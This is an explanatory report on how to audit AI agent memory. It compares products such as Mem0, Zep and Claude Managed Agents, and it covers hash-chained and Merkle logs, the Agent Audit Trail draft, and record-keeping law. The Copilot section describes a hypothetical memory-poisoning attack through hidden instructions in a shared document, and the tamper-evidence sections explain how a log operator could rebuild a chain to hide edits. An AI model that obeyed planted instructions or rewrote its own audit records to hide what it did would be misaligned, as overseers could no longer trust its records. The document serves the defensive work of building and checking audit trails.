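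Keeping the originals doesn't necessarily make an agent perform better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested a version of compaction that first saves the full context to a file the agent can open later, and found that this version did not consistently beat an ordinary summary. The file may still be the only record of what the user asked for, though a developer who looks only at benchmark scores might conclude that it wastes storage.

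Deleting old lessons, however, can improve performance. In the puzzle test, agents that could delete lessons scored 64.0%, compared with 50.0% for agents that could only add them. But an investigator may need a deleted lesson to explain an agent's decision. The software can meet both needs by removing the lesson from what the agent reads and keeping it in an archive, as versioned memory stores do.

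Research has paid more attention to helping agents remember than to explaining what they did. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents with lasting memory. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving memories, 88 touch on auditing how an agent used them, and 27 touch on rollback, which means undoing the effects of a bad memory. The collection is incomplete, but the difference is large. Ding and colleagues also point out that a summary can lose the references to its sources and still do well on the usual tests of recall.

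Liu and Zhao's results suggest that it would be a mistake for a company to save space by keeping only the passages that each memory cites. In their sample, 112 sound memories had incomplete citations, and an auditor with only the cited passages could not have confirmed them. The same auditor would probably have accepted the false memory about Tim's violin, because the passage that exposed it was not cited.

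Even a complete set of sources doesn't show what the agent read when it acted. If the software replaces the careless rule with the careful one after a wrong refund, an investigator will find the March note and the careful rule, and may conclude that the agent ignored its instructions. As with Pan's hypothetical refund agent, the company also needs the old versions of the rule and their dates.

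## Agent memory that can be updated without losing its history

Software can update an agent's memory without erasing what was there before, and several products now do so in different ways. In this invented example, a customer moves from plan A, which costs $50 a month, to plan B, which costs $20, on 1 June. She tells the company's support agent on 3 June. On 10 June, after an outage, the agent refunds her one month's fee and pays her $50. In August an auditor notices that the refund was $30 too high. There are three likely explanations:

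- The memory still listed only plan A on 10 June, because the software had missed or delayed the update.
- The memory listed plan B, but the agent's search returned an old entry for plan A.
- The agent read the entry for plan B and used the wrong price anyway.

These need different repairs, as do the two possible faults in Pan's refund case. The auditor first has to find out what the memory contained on 10 June, and how easy that is depends on the memory's design.

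### Mem0, before and after April 2026

Mem0 sells memory software for agents and publishes an open-source version. Its older software updated memories in two steps, according to Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026). A language model first picked out facts from a conversation, such as "the customer is on plan B". It then compared these facts with the stored memories and chose whether to add, update or delete a memory. If the stored memory was "the customer is on plan A", the model would change it to "plan B", and the agent could no longer read the old entry.

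*Memory of Memory* (Qin and Lu, 2026) describes memory of this kind as losing its earlier state. The agent can no longer read that state, but Mem0 keeps a separate history of each memory. According to Mem0's reference documentation, each entry in the history contains the old and new text, the type of change, the conversation that led to it and the time. The auditor could see that the memory changed from plan A to plan B on 3 June, which rules out the first explanation.

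The history has weak points. The auditor has to look up the history by the memory's ID, so if the software deleted the entry for plan A and created a new one for plan B, the auditor needs both IDs. A bug-fix note from Mem0 also suggests that, in the open-source version, the command for resetting the memory deletes the history too.

In April 2026 Mem0 announced software that only adds memories. The company explained that overwriting had sometimes erased important details and deleting had removed facts that mattered later. Now, when "plan A" changes to "plan B", the store keeps both with their dates. Mem0's *Platform*, a guide for existing users, adds that the new software does not reprocess older memories, so an entry that the old software overwrote in March stays overwritten.

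Keeping both entries helps the auditor but complicates the search, which must rank plan B above plan A. In the company's own tests, the overall score on LongMemEval, a benchmark of long conversations, rose from 67.8 to 94.4. On BEAM, which uses much longer histories, the new software scored only 35.7 for resolving contradictions with a million tokens of history, and 32.5 with ten million.

The new software also stores what the agent says and gives it the same weight as what the user says. For example, "I've refunded your $50 monthly fee" would become a memory. The auditor would have another record of the refund, but in a later session the agent might take the memory as evidence that the customer pays $50 a month.

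### Zep's dated graph

Zep stores facts as links between people and things. In the example, one link connects the customer to plan A. Going by Qin and Lu's description, when she changes plan, the software marks that link as no longer valid, gives it an end date and adds a link to plan B. They class the design as bitemporal, meaning that it stores when something happened separately from when the software recorded it. The auditor should therefore be able to see that plan A ended on 1 June and that the software recorded this on 3 June.

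An agent may be unable to reuse an old fact that an auditor can still read. In one of Qin and Lu's tests, each memory system received a wrong update and later a message withdrawing it. The message didn't repeat the original value, so the system had to find it in storage. Zep still held the original value in all 140 cases but never restored it, because Zep has no operation that makes an invalid link valid again. If the company had entered the move to plan B by mistake and then withdrawn it, the agent might keep paying refunds at plan B's price.

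Zep also settles conflicts by date. When two reports disagreed and nothing showed which was right, both stayed valid in only 10.7% of the graphs.

Qin and Lu compared Zep with their own system, and they ran Zep with a small language model that missed many facts. In another of their tests, a larger model raised Zep's accuracy on direct questions from 15% to 77%. They did not report results for the withdrawal test with the larger model.

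### Versions in Claude Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's hosted service for running agents. Its memory consists of text files that the agent opens and edits like any other files. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a file creates a version that later edits can't alter. If the agent replaces "plan A" with "plan B" in a customer's file, the file shows only plan B, but the version with plan A stays in the history.

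Each version includes the time, the kind of change and who made it. According to Anthropic's *Memory Versions*, the change can be made by a person, a program with its own account, the holder of an API key, or an agent in a particular session. For an agent, the entry names the session and not the person who started it, so the auditor has to open the session to find the message that led to the change. The recorded time is when the agent wrote the file, so the date of the customer's move, 1 June, is on record only if the agent put it in the text.

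To undo a bad change, a developer copies the old text back into the file. This creates another version, so the history contains both the mistake and the repair. A developer can also redact an old version, for example because it contains a password or a user has asked for deletion. Redaction removes the text and the file's path but leaves the time, the kind of change and who made it. If somebody had redacted the version with plan A, the auditor would know that the file changed on 3 June but not what it contained before.

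The retention limit could cause more trouble for an auditor. In June 2026, Anthropic promised in its guide to keep versions for 30 days, and "recent versions" for longer, without saying how many. The newer reference page mentions a retention period but doesn't give its length. The 10 June version of the customer's file should still be there in August if nobody has edited the file since, but it may be gone if the agent edits the file several times a week. Anthropic advises developers who need a longer history to export the versions, and a company that accepts refund disputes for a year would have to do so.

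### Dreaming

Agents write their notes a little at a time, so a memory store gradually fills with duplicates and outdated entries. On 6 May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), Anthropic introduced "dreaming", a feature that cleans them up. Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, still labels it a research preview. A dream works as follows.

1. The developer picks one memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions, and a Claude model to do the work. Instructions are optional and can name topics to focus on or content to leave alone.
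2. The software copies the store.
3. The model reads the store and the session transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns that it finds across sessions. This usually takes from a few minutes to a few hours.
4. The result is a separate new store, and the old one remains as it was.
5. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions or discards it.

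If one of the support agent's notes lists "plan A" and another lists "plan B", a dream in July would probably keep only plan B, but both notes would still be in the old store.

According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), developers can let dreaming update memory automatically or review the changes first. Since a dream never edits the old store, automatic updating presumably means the developer's own software attaches the new store to later sessions without anyone reading it. A session that is already running keeps the old store, because developers can attach a store only when a session begins.

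Repeated rewriting made agents less accurate in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which is a good reason to choose the review. The same announcement reports that completion rates for the legal AI company Harvey's agents rose about sixfold with dreaming, but gives no details of the tests. Reviewing could take a lot of work, since a store can hold 2,000 files. A reviewer would need a list of the differences between the two stores, and could start with rules that have lost a condition, such as a manager's approval.

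Anthropic's memory guide suggests archiving or deleting the old store after the switch. Archiving is much better for auditing because it makes the store read-only, while deleting the store removes every version in it. The dream also leaves a transcript, so an auditor can check what the model read before it dropped an entry.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot's log

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, adds an entry to the organisation's audit log when it updates a memory. Microsoft presents the log mainly as a defence against attacks. In its hypothetical example, an attacker hides instructions in a shared document. Nothing happens when the assistant processes the document, but days later a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the instructions, and the assistant stores what the attacker wanted it to remember. Security staff can search the log for memory updates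 and compare them with other activity at the time.

In the refund case, this log would show that the memory changed on 3 June. Microsoft doesn't specify whether the entry includes the old and new text, so the log might not show the change from plan A to plan B. The company's stated goal is to trace a memory from its source content to its influence on later interactions, but it lists only the recording of updates as something security staff can use today.

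### Memory of Memory

Qin and Lu's own system, P-Mem, decides which value is current as soon as new information arrives, and keeps the old value along with its relation to the new one. A language model extracts each fact and labels it, for example as "customer's plan". The software then checks whether an existing label means the same thing. Without this check, "plan" and "current subscription" could become separate entries, and plan A would remain current in one of them. Finally, the model chooses one of six operations.

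| New information | Operation | Current value afterwards | What happens to the other value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I moved from plan A to plan B" | Accept | Plan B | Plan A stays, marked as superseded |
| "You had me on plan A, but that was wrong. I'm on plan B" | Reject | Plan B | Plan A stays, marked as wrong |
| A second report gives plan B, with no sign of which report is right | Contest | Plan A, flagged as disputed | Plan B stays as an alternative |
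| The billing department settles the dispute in favour of plan B | Resolve | Plan B | Plan A stays, marked as wrong |
| "We entered the move to plan B by mistake" | Revoke | Plan A again | Plan B stays, marked as revoked |
| "I'm still on plan A" | No change | Plan A | The message counts as further support |

An auditor can use the difference between "accept" and "reject" to tell whether the old value had become outdated or was wrong from the start.

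In the withdrawal test that Zep failed, P-Mem recovered the original value every time, but never when its history was switched off. A much simpler system, which kept every message and searched them all, recovered 97.9% of the values when the withdrawal immediately followed the error and 92.0% when 32 other events separated them. Most of the benefit therefore came from simply keeping the old value.

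The links between values mattered more when a fact changed repeatedly. In a test based on simulated household tasks, an object moved up to eight times and the system had to give its current location. P-Mem was always right. After eight moves, searching the raw messages gave the right answer only 25% of the time, or 64.3% when the messages were numbered. When Qin and Lu gave the model the object's moves in the right order, it scored 94.3%, so its main difficulty was working out the order.

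Another test used streams of 455 to 18,332 facts, in which later facts replaced earlier ones. P-Mem answered 88% to 95% of direct questions correctly, and a plain list of numbered facts did about as well, at 90% to 94%. For a question like "which plan is she on?", numbering the entries may be enough. When a question required combining several facts, P-Mem scored 41% against the list's 14% on the shortest stream, but only 11% against 8% on the longest, a difference that could be chance. The older Mem0 gave outdated answers to between 44% and 59% of questions about replaced facts. Its makers designed it for conversations, and Qin and Lu did not test the add-only version.

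Ordinary conversation was harder for P-Mem. On 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed, it gave outdated answers 10.9% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the rival system MemoryOS. According to the abstract, the graph of stored values was responsible for this result, but according to the appendix, the model compared the retrieved messages when each question was asked and dropped the older ones. When P-Mem answered from its stored current values alone, a third of its answers were outdated. It had missed facts that people mentioned in passing and had filed the same fact under different labels. For example, if a customer writes "plan B is so much cheaper", the agent's memory might still list them on plan A. A larger model missed fewer facts but still filed the same fact under different labels.

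P-Mem also treats the latest information to arrive as the current value, which was always correct in these tests. If the company processed a May invoice on 12 June, the software could make plan A current again. It doesn't check who supplied the information either, so a stranger's message could supersede an entry from the billing department.

### PACMI and the memories that depend on a changed fact

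Correcting the plan doesn't correct the conclusions the agent drew from it. Suppose the agent had also stored two notes, "a month's refund is $50" and "pay $50 after the next outage". Both depend on plan A, but neither mentions it, so a search for "plan A" would miss them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, propose a method called cascading invalidation for finding such notes.

1. The software receives the news that the customer is on plan B. A language model compares it with up to six stored memories and classifies each relation, for example as a duplicate, an update, a contradiction or unrelated.
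2. The entry for plan A, which the news directly replaces, becomes "superseded".
3. The software follows the links from that entry. The note that a refund is $50 rests on plan A, so it becomes "needs verification".
4. The instruction to pay $50 uses that note, so it becomes "historical only".
5. A memory with no link to plan A, such as the customer's preferred language, stays active.

The store keeps the text of every memory. The search favours active entries for questions about the present, and superseded and historical entries for questions about the past. The software also checks whether a question, such as "what refund is she due on plan A?", contains an outdated assumption, and if so gives the agent both the old and current facts.

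Wang and colleagues built 100 test cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. One question was about the present, one was about the past, and one wrongly assumed that an outdated situation was still current. PACMI answered 297 of the 300 questions correctly, and the best rival answered 271. The whole difference came from the questions with an outdated assumption, where PACMI scored 97% and the rival 71%.

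With one of the other methods, which rewrote memories in place, the agent answered only 42% of the questions about the past, while with PACMI it answered all of them. In one case, the rewriting method had changed a person's profession from accountant to data scientist, and the agent could no longer say what the person had done before. This result is unsurprising, but it directly measures how much overwriting reduces the agent's own ability to recall the past.

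The evidence for the cascade is weaker. Removing it raised the number of wrong answers on those 100 questions from 3 to 11, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Removing the check for outdated assumptions raised the number from 3 to 50. Each case contained only seven records, and the agent saw five at a time, so it could often notice the change without help. The cascade might matter more in a store with thousands of memories, but nobody has tested that.

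The method's largest practical gap is that the researchers supplied the links between memories. A real agent would have to record them when it wrote each note or infer them later, and a missing link would leave the $50 note active. If the agent had copied the customer's address from her plan A contract, a wrong link between the two might lead the software to treat the address as doubtful, even though she hasn't moved. The test could not reveal such mistakes, because every memory further down a chain really was affected. The grader was also a language model from the same family as the one that wrote the answers.

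### What was stored and what the agent read

A version history can show whether the first of the auditor's three explanations is correct. To tell the other two apart, the auditor also needs a record of what the agent read before it paid the refund.

| Why the agent paid $50 | What the version history shows | What a log of the agent's reading shows |
|---|---|---|
| The software had missed or delayed the update | No entry for plan B by 10 June | Plan A |
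| The search returned an old entry | An entry for plan B from 3 June | Plan A |
| The agent used the wrong price for plan B | An entry for plan B from 3 June | Plan B |

Errors after storage may be common. When Qin and Lu examined 29 wrong answers to direct questions in the test with streams of facts, they traced only 2 to a missing value in the store. In the other 27 cases the store held the right answer, so its history would not have shown what went wrong. P-Mem is designed to link each version of a memory to the tasks that read it, which is what the auditor needs, but none of the reported tests used this link.

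In Claude Managed Agents, memory versions record only changes. The agent's reads appear in the session transcript, along with the text they returned. Anthropic keeps these transcripts until the developer deletes them. A company that exports the versions but deletes the transcripts can check only the first explanation.

With software like Mem0's, the company has to save the search results when the agent acts, because it can't reliably recreate them later. By August the store contains new memories that can displace older ones from the results. Mem0's optional "memory decay" setting also ranks recently used memories higher, so the same search can return the same entries in a different order. Even with saved results, the auditor might see that plan A came first without finding out why, because the results include a score for each memory but not the date signals that contributed to it.

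Even a complete log of what the agent read doesn't prove what it relied on. If both plans were in its context, the $50 refund suggests that it used plan A, but only because the prices differ. The company could test this by rerunning the agent on the saved context, with and without the old entry for plan A. It would need to run each version several times, since the same input can produce different outputs. If the $50 refunds mostly disappear without the entry, the entry was probably the cause. The company can only run this test if it saved the exact text in the agent's context on 10 June.

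## Logs that reveal later changes

The auditor of the $50 refund has so far relied on the company's own records. If an employee had edited the memory history in July, the auditor might have found a tidy but false account in August. Software that only allows new entries doesn't prevent this, because whoever administers the database can usually get around it. A tamper-evident log can't prevent such an edit either, but it lets other people detect it.

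### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns any text or file into a short, fixed-length value called its hash. The same input always gives the same hash, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64-character hashes. Its hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and its hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so getting the same hash as before is strong evidence that a text hasn't changed.

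Storing a hash beside each log entry gives little protection, because someone who edits the entry can also replace its hash. A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous hash in each calculation:

h_i = H(record_i, h_(i−1))

Here H is the hash function, record_i is the entry at position i, and h_(i−1) is the hash stored with the entry before it. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros, in place of h_(i−1).

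The refund might leave these three entries. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 June: memory changed from plan A to plan B | 4f2a |
| 2 | 10 June, 14:00: search returned "plan A" | 91c7 |
| 3 | 10 June, 14:01: agent paid $50 | d05e |

Suppose an engineer changes "plan A" in entry 2 to "plan B" to hide that his search software returned an outdated entry. The auditor checks the log by recalculating each entry's hash from its record and the previous stored hash. For entry 2 she gets b83d instead of the stored 91c7, so that check fails. The checks on entries 1 and 3 still pass because their inputs haven't changed.

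If the engineer replaces 91c7 with b83d, entry 2 passes but entry 3 fails, because its hash, d05e, was based on 91c7. He then has to replace d05e with 2e16.

| What the engineer changes | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Latest hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Passes | Passes | Passes | d05e |
| The text of entry 2 | Passes | Fails | Passes | d05e |
| Also the hash of entry 2 | Passes | Passes | Fails | d05e |
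| Also the hash of entry 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes | 2e16 |

In the last row, the false log passes every check. A longer log would not stop the operator, since an ordinary computer can recalculate a million hashes in minutes. A hash chain therefore reveals careless edits and edits by someone with access to only part of the log, but an operator who controls the whole log can rebuild the chain to hide a change.

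### A copy of the latest hash held outside

The company could remedy this by sending the latest hash every evening to an outside party, often called a witness, with the date and a digital signature. The company signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the engineer rebuilds the chain in July, it no longer leads to d05e, the hash the witness received on 10 June. The company can't plausibly claim that the witness invented that hash, because the company signed it.

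The copy also reveals if someone has cut the log short. If the engineer deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, but the witness knows that the log was once longer. The witness needs only the hash, so the company doesn't have to hand over any customer data.

An evening copy can't reveal an edit made at 14:05 that afternoon, so an insider can change a new entry unnoticed until the next copy is made. A mismatch with the witness's daily hashes can narrow a later change down to one day, but the auditor needs a backup to learn that entry 2 originally contained "plan A". The witness also has to be independent of the company in practice, or the two could replace the copy together.

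### Short proofs with Merkle trees

Proving something about a single entry is awkward with a chain. To show the customer that entry 1 led to the latest hash, the company would have to give her every later entry, including those about other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

Suppose a log has four entries whose hashes are a, b, c and d. The software hashes a and b together to get ab, and c and d together to get cd. It then hashes ab and cd together to get the root, which depends on all four entries. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company gives the customer that entry and two hashes, d and ab. She hashes the entry to get c, hashes c with d to get cd, and hashes ab with cd. If the result equals the root, the entry was in the log. She learns nothing about the other three entries except the hashes d and ab.

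Doubling the log's length adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log with one million entries needs a proof of at most 20 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proof is at most 640 bytes.

The customer still has to get the root from someone she trusts. Otherwise the company could build one tree for her and a different one for the auditor, and give each of them a valid proof. A witness who gives everyone the same signed root prevents this. The best-known use of such trees is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that records the security certificates issued for websites.

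### The Agent Audit Trail draft

Companies that want to log their agents' actions in this way have no agreed format. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes one. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards.

In the August 2026 version, each record has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent and its software version, the session, the type of action, the outcome and the hash of the previous record. The seven types of action include calling a tool, making a decision and passing a case to a human. The name of the language model is optional, although an investigator will usually need it.

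This version adds one mandatory field, which specifies whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A log written only afterwards can't show that anyone authorised a payment before the money left. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the draft therefore requires a record of the authorisation before any payment, and expects a second record of the result.

The chain differs slightly from the formula above because each record contains a hash of the entire previous record. An edit to entry 2 therefore shows up as a mismatch in entry 3. The chain alone doesn't protect the last record, because no later record contains its hash. A session should end with a closing record whose "session hash" covers all the earlier ones, and an outside party can hold that value.

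Signatures are optional, and they don't help if the agent signs its own records with a key the company controls, because the company can rebuild the chain and sign it again. Sharif recommends stronger measures for more sensitive systems, including a separate component to write and sign the records and a second copy of the log kept by a different party. He also recommends storing the session hashes in a separate append-only system. But these are recommendations, so a company could follow every mandatory rule and still rewrite its whole log undetected.

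Processing time and storage are unlikely to be obstacles. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing add about 2 milliseconds per record, and that an agent writing 10,000 records a day would need 10 to 20 megabytes to store them. A timestamp from an outside authority takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, but one timestamp can cover a batch of records.

The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard. The IETF's page for Sharif's first version, from March 2026, lists no publication stream or intended status. The August version expires on 19 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it, and under its standard notice, it should be cited only as "work in progress".

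It also has competitors. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) gives the signing key to the log's operator, so that an agent can't forge its own trail. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), updated in September, proposes another approach. A company that adopts one format now may have to convert its logs later. Conversion would change the records and therefore their hashes, so the company would also have to keep the originals.

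### Three designs for agent memory

The Agent Audit Trail covers what an agent does. Other proposals apply the same techniques to what it remembers.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a memory store that keeps every entry and changes only how readily the search returns it. Each entry has a weight between 0.1 and 3.0. Every change of weight adds a signed link to a hash chain, containing the old weight, the new weight and the hash of the record that authorised the change. The search also returns a signed receipt for the entries it supplied and their order. The auditor could tell from such a receipt whether the agent had received the entry for plan A or plan B on 10 June.

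The software handled every case correctly in Saidi's own tests, including unauthorised changes and tampering. A change of weight took about 5 milliseconds and used just under a kilobyte of storage. Saidi acknowledges that a database administrator with full powers could still rewrite the storage, so an outside verifier needs its own trusted copy of the public keys.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) signs each memory with the key of whoever wrote it, whether a user, a tool or the agent, and adds it to a Merkle log. Before the agent can use a memory, the software checks the signature and the proof that the memory is in the log. Each memory also lists the earlier ones that influenced it. To delete a memory, the software adds a marker with the reason and leaves the original entry in the log.

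Ouyang and Hou built this system and tested it with three scripted kinds of malicious content. Signatures and the Merkle log alone stopped one kind, while the full system, which also traces where each memory came from, stopped all three. The other two kinds got past the signatures and log because the agent had written and signed the memory itself, based on an untrustworthy source, and a valid signature identifies an entry's writer but not the writer's source.

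The tests provide less evidence about whether the system would catch a company that rewrites its own log, because Ouyang and Hou assume that the machine running the agent is trustworthy and keep the root of the tree there. That is reasonable for stopping outside attackers, but in a dispute where the company is under suspicion, someone else would have to hold the root.

When the log grew 16-fold, from 16 entries to 256, the measured time to make a proof rose more than 18-fold, from 16 to 299 microseconds. The paper attributes this time to the number of levels in the tree, but that number only doubled, from four to eight. The program may be rebuilding the tree for every proof. If the time kept growing as fast as it did here, making a proof from a log of one million entries would take more than a second, although the proof would contain only 20 hashes.

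*On Immutable Memory Systems for Artificial Agents* (Wright, 2025) proposes publishing the root of each tree on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many independent computers. This would supply the outside witness that MemLineage lacks. Nobody could delete or edit a memory, and every correction would be a new entry that refers to the old one.

Wright's paper consists of definitions and formulas, with no working system or experiment. Wright promises agents that "cannot hallucinate, cannot fabricate". That could only be true of an agent that derives every statement from recorded facts by formal logic, which language models don't do. Even such an agent would draw false conclusions from a false entry on the ledger.

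The proposal also forbids a new entry from contradicting the entries it builds on. This makes an ordinary change of plan difficult to record, because "the customer is on plan B" contradicts "the customer is on plan A". Even a memory that nobody can alter therefore needs event times, and Wright attaches a time or context to such statements so that "on plan A as of 1 May" and "on plan B as of 1 June" can both stand.

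### What a verified log leaves open

A log can pass every check and still contain false entries, because the hashes only detect changes made after an entry is written. As Saidi puts it, "A false claim can be correctly signed." The example session in the Agent Audit Trail draft contains a small error of this kind, and its hashes would still verify. One record, for a call to a sanctions-screening service, is labeled as written before the action, but it gives the call's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known in advance.

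A valid chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the agent pays a second refund and never logs it, the next record follows the previous one and no gap appears. Sharif requires software to add a record after a crash to mark the interruption, but this works only if the software detects that something is missing. A separate component that records the agent's traffic makes omissions harder, unless the payment goes through a channel that the component doesn't monitor. The auditor's best check is to compare the log with a record from elsewhere, such as a bank statement. If the statement lists two refunds and the log has one, the log is incomplete even if all its hashes match.

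The log also cannot show whether the decision was sound. It might prove that the agent read "plan B" and paid $50, but the auditor has to check the refund policy to decide whether $50 was too much.

### Removing personal content from the log

Suppose the customer closes her account in July and asks the company to delete her data, as may be her legal right. If the chain covers the words "plan A" directly, deleting them makes the check fail, just as the engineer's edit did. The company can avoid this if it designed the log for deletion from the start.

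One method is to keep the text in a separate store and put only its hash in the log. The company can then delete the text without changing the log. The other method is to encrypt the text with a key used for nothing else, put the encrypted version in the log, and destroy the key on request.

| After the deletion | Text stored apart and deleted | Text encrypted and key destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chain still verify? | Yes | Yes |
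| Can anyone read the text in the log? | No, the log has only a hash | No |
| What about backups? | The company must find and delete every copy of the text | Encrypted copies become unreadable, if no copy of the key survives |
| Can anyone check a copy of the text that turns up later? | Yes, by hashing it | No, unless the log also has a hash of the original text |

The first method is weak when the text is short or predictable. Someone who suspects that the deleted words were "plan A" or "plan B" can hash both and see which one matches. Dates of birth are not much safer, since a century has only about 36,500 days. The Agent Audit Trail forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and uses hashes instead. The draft claims that its fingerprint of the full content can't be reversed, but someone who can guess the content can check the guess without reversing the fingerprint. Elsewhere, Sharif does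 tell companies to look for personal data "even in hashed form".

A company can prevent guessing by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, storing the number with the text, and deleting both together. After that, nobody can test a guess or check a genuine copy of the text unless they kept the number. The company can't block guesses while still allowing copies to be checked, because both use the same calculation.

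The draft's rule for deleting whole records creates another problem. The software replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time and links, gives a reason for the deletion, and includes the hash of the original record. The next record in the chain matches that old hash, not the tombstone, so the chain doesn't protect the stated reason or the date of deletion. An employee could therefore disguise the removal of an embarrassing record as a privacy request. The tombstone also keeps the original signature, which no longer matches the changed record, and the draft's list of checks makes no exception for this. MemLineage's method of adding the deletion as a new entry is safer because the root of the tree then covers the deletion too.

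The designs for agent memory make it hard to delete one person's data. MutMem's only destructive operation is a signed purge of the entire memory. Wright's design encrypts each piece of data with its own key, but derives those keys as needed from a secret shared by the user and the agent. The software could therefore recreate a destroyed key as long as the secret exists, and destroying the secret would make everything encrypted with it unreadable.

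Ding and colleagues warn that information from a deleted record can also remain in memories derived from it. MemLineage's lists of earlier memories, if complete, could help the company find notes such as "a month's refund is $50".

By August the auditor would have a log that still passes verification but no longer contains the customer's plan. She could confirm that the memory changed on 3 June, that the agent searched it on 10 June and that the agent paid $50. She could not read what the search returned, so she might be unable to tell a search fault from a pricing mistake. The company can prevent this by also logging the version number of each memory the agent reads. If the log shows that the agent received version 1 a week after version 2 replaced it, the auditor can tell that the search was at fault without knowing what either version contained.

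## Laws that require records to be kept, corrected and deleted

When a customer asks a company to delete her data, one law may require the company to erase text that another law requires it to keep. Correcting a record causes less trouble than deleting it, because an organisation can show users the right answer and still store the wrong one as history, as some American rules have required for decades. Deletion removes that evidence. The duties to delete and to keep conflicted in 2025, when a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that ChatGPT users had deleted.

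### Rules that let people change a record but not hide it

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required audit trails for many electronic records, including drug trial results, since 1997 (21 CFR 11.10(e)). Software must automatically log the date and time whenever an operator creates, modifies or deletes a record. Under the rule, "record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information", and the company must keep the trail for at least as long as the record.

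Suppose a nurse in a drug trial enters a patient's temperature as 38.9°C and corrects it to 36.9°C the next day. The database may show 36.9 as the current value, but an FDA inspector must still be able to find the 38.9 and the time of each entry. A fever can be a side effect of the drug, so the company has a motive to hide fevers. The rule doesn't require the nurse to explain the correction. A related rule for laboratory studies, 21 CFR 58.130, does require a reason, according to FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection*.

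The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has a similar rule for stockbrokers, Rule 17a-4, which used to require them to keep electronic records only on storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. A 2022 amendment, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023, kept that option and added another, as the SEC explains in its answers to brokers' questions. Under the new option, in Rule 17a-4(f), brokers may use software that lets people modify or delete a record but can still recreate the original.

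The audit trail must record every modification and deletion, when it was made and, "if applicable", who made it. FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart from the brokers' self-regulatory body, notes that a firm can apparently use the audit trail for some records and unerasable storage for others. If an employee changes an order from 1,000 shares to 100, the record may show 100, but the broker must be able to produce the version with 1,000.

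Neither provision mentions AI, but each could still apply to an AI output or memory that forms part of a record the company has to keep. A message from a broker's AI agent to a customer about a trade would probably qualify, while the agent's private note that the customer prefers short emails might not. The FDA's logging duty covers "operator entries and actions", so it applies more clearly to a nurse editing a record than to software that rewrites records overnight. The FDA's ban on obscuring earlier information is not limited to operators. California's law on AI-drafted police reports explicitly requires police to keep the first AI draft.

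### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits. The invented benefits office, which refused an application that scored 48 on 3 March and later rescored it at 57, would have to follow the Act if it were in an EU country.

The logging duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and hiring. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. The table assumes the refusal comes after 2 December 2027.

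| Article | What it requires | What it would mean for the refusal of 3 March |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how it works | The change from version 1 to version 2 may belong in the log, but the article doesn't mention scores |
| 19 | The provider, which supplies the system, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months | The software company might delete its logs in September |
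| 26(6) | The deployer, which uses the system, has the same duty for the logs it controls | The benefits office might delete its logs in September too |
| 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person whom it significantly affects | The applicant can ask why the office refused her |

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 has no such list for benefits systems, so a provider could argue that a log of start times and error messages is enough, even without scores. An office that overwrote the 48 with the 57 would not clearly break Article 12, which has nothing like the FDA's ban on obscuring earlier information.

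Six months is the minimum period for keeping logs. If appeals against refused benefits often take a year, keeping logs for only six months hardly suits the system's purpose. But Articles 19 and 26(6) allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation explains how the model works and doesn't record the decision about a particular applicant.

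Article 86 provides the best argument for keeping an original output. It gives the applicant a right to an explanation of the decision the office took in March, and an explanation based on version 2 and the corrected income would describe a different decision. The office therefore needs the original output of 48, the old income figure and some account of version 1. However, Article 86 doesn't expressly require the office to store any of these. It also sets no deadline for requesting an explanation, so the applicant could ask in October, after the office has lawfully deleted the logs. The date Article 86 starts to apply is also less clear, because it is outside the chapter that contains the other high-risk duties.

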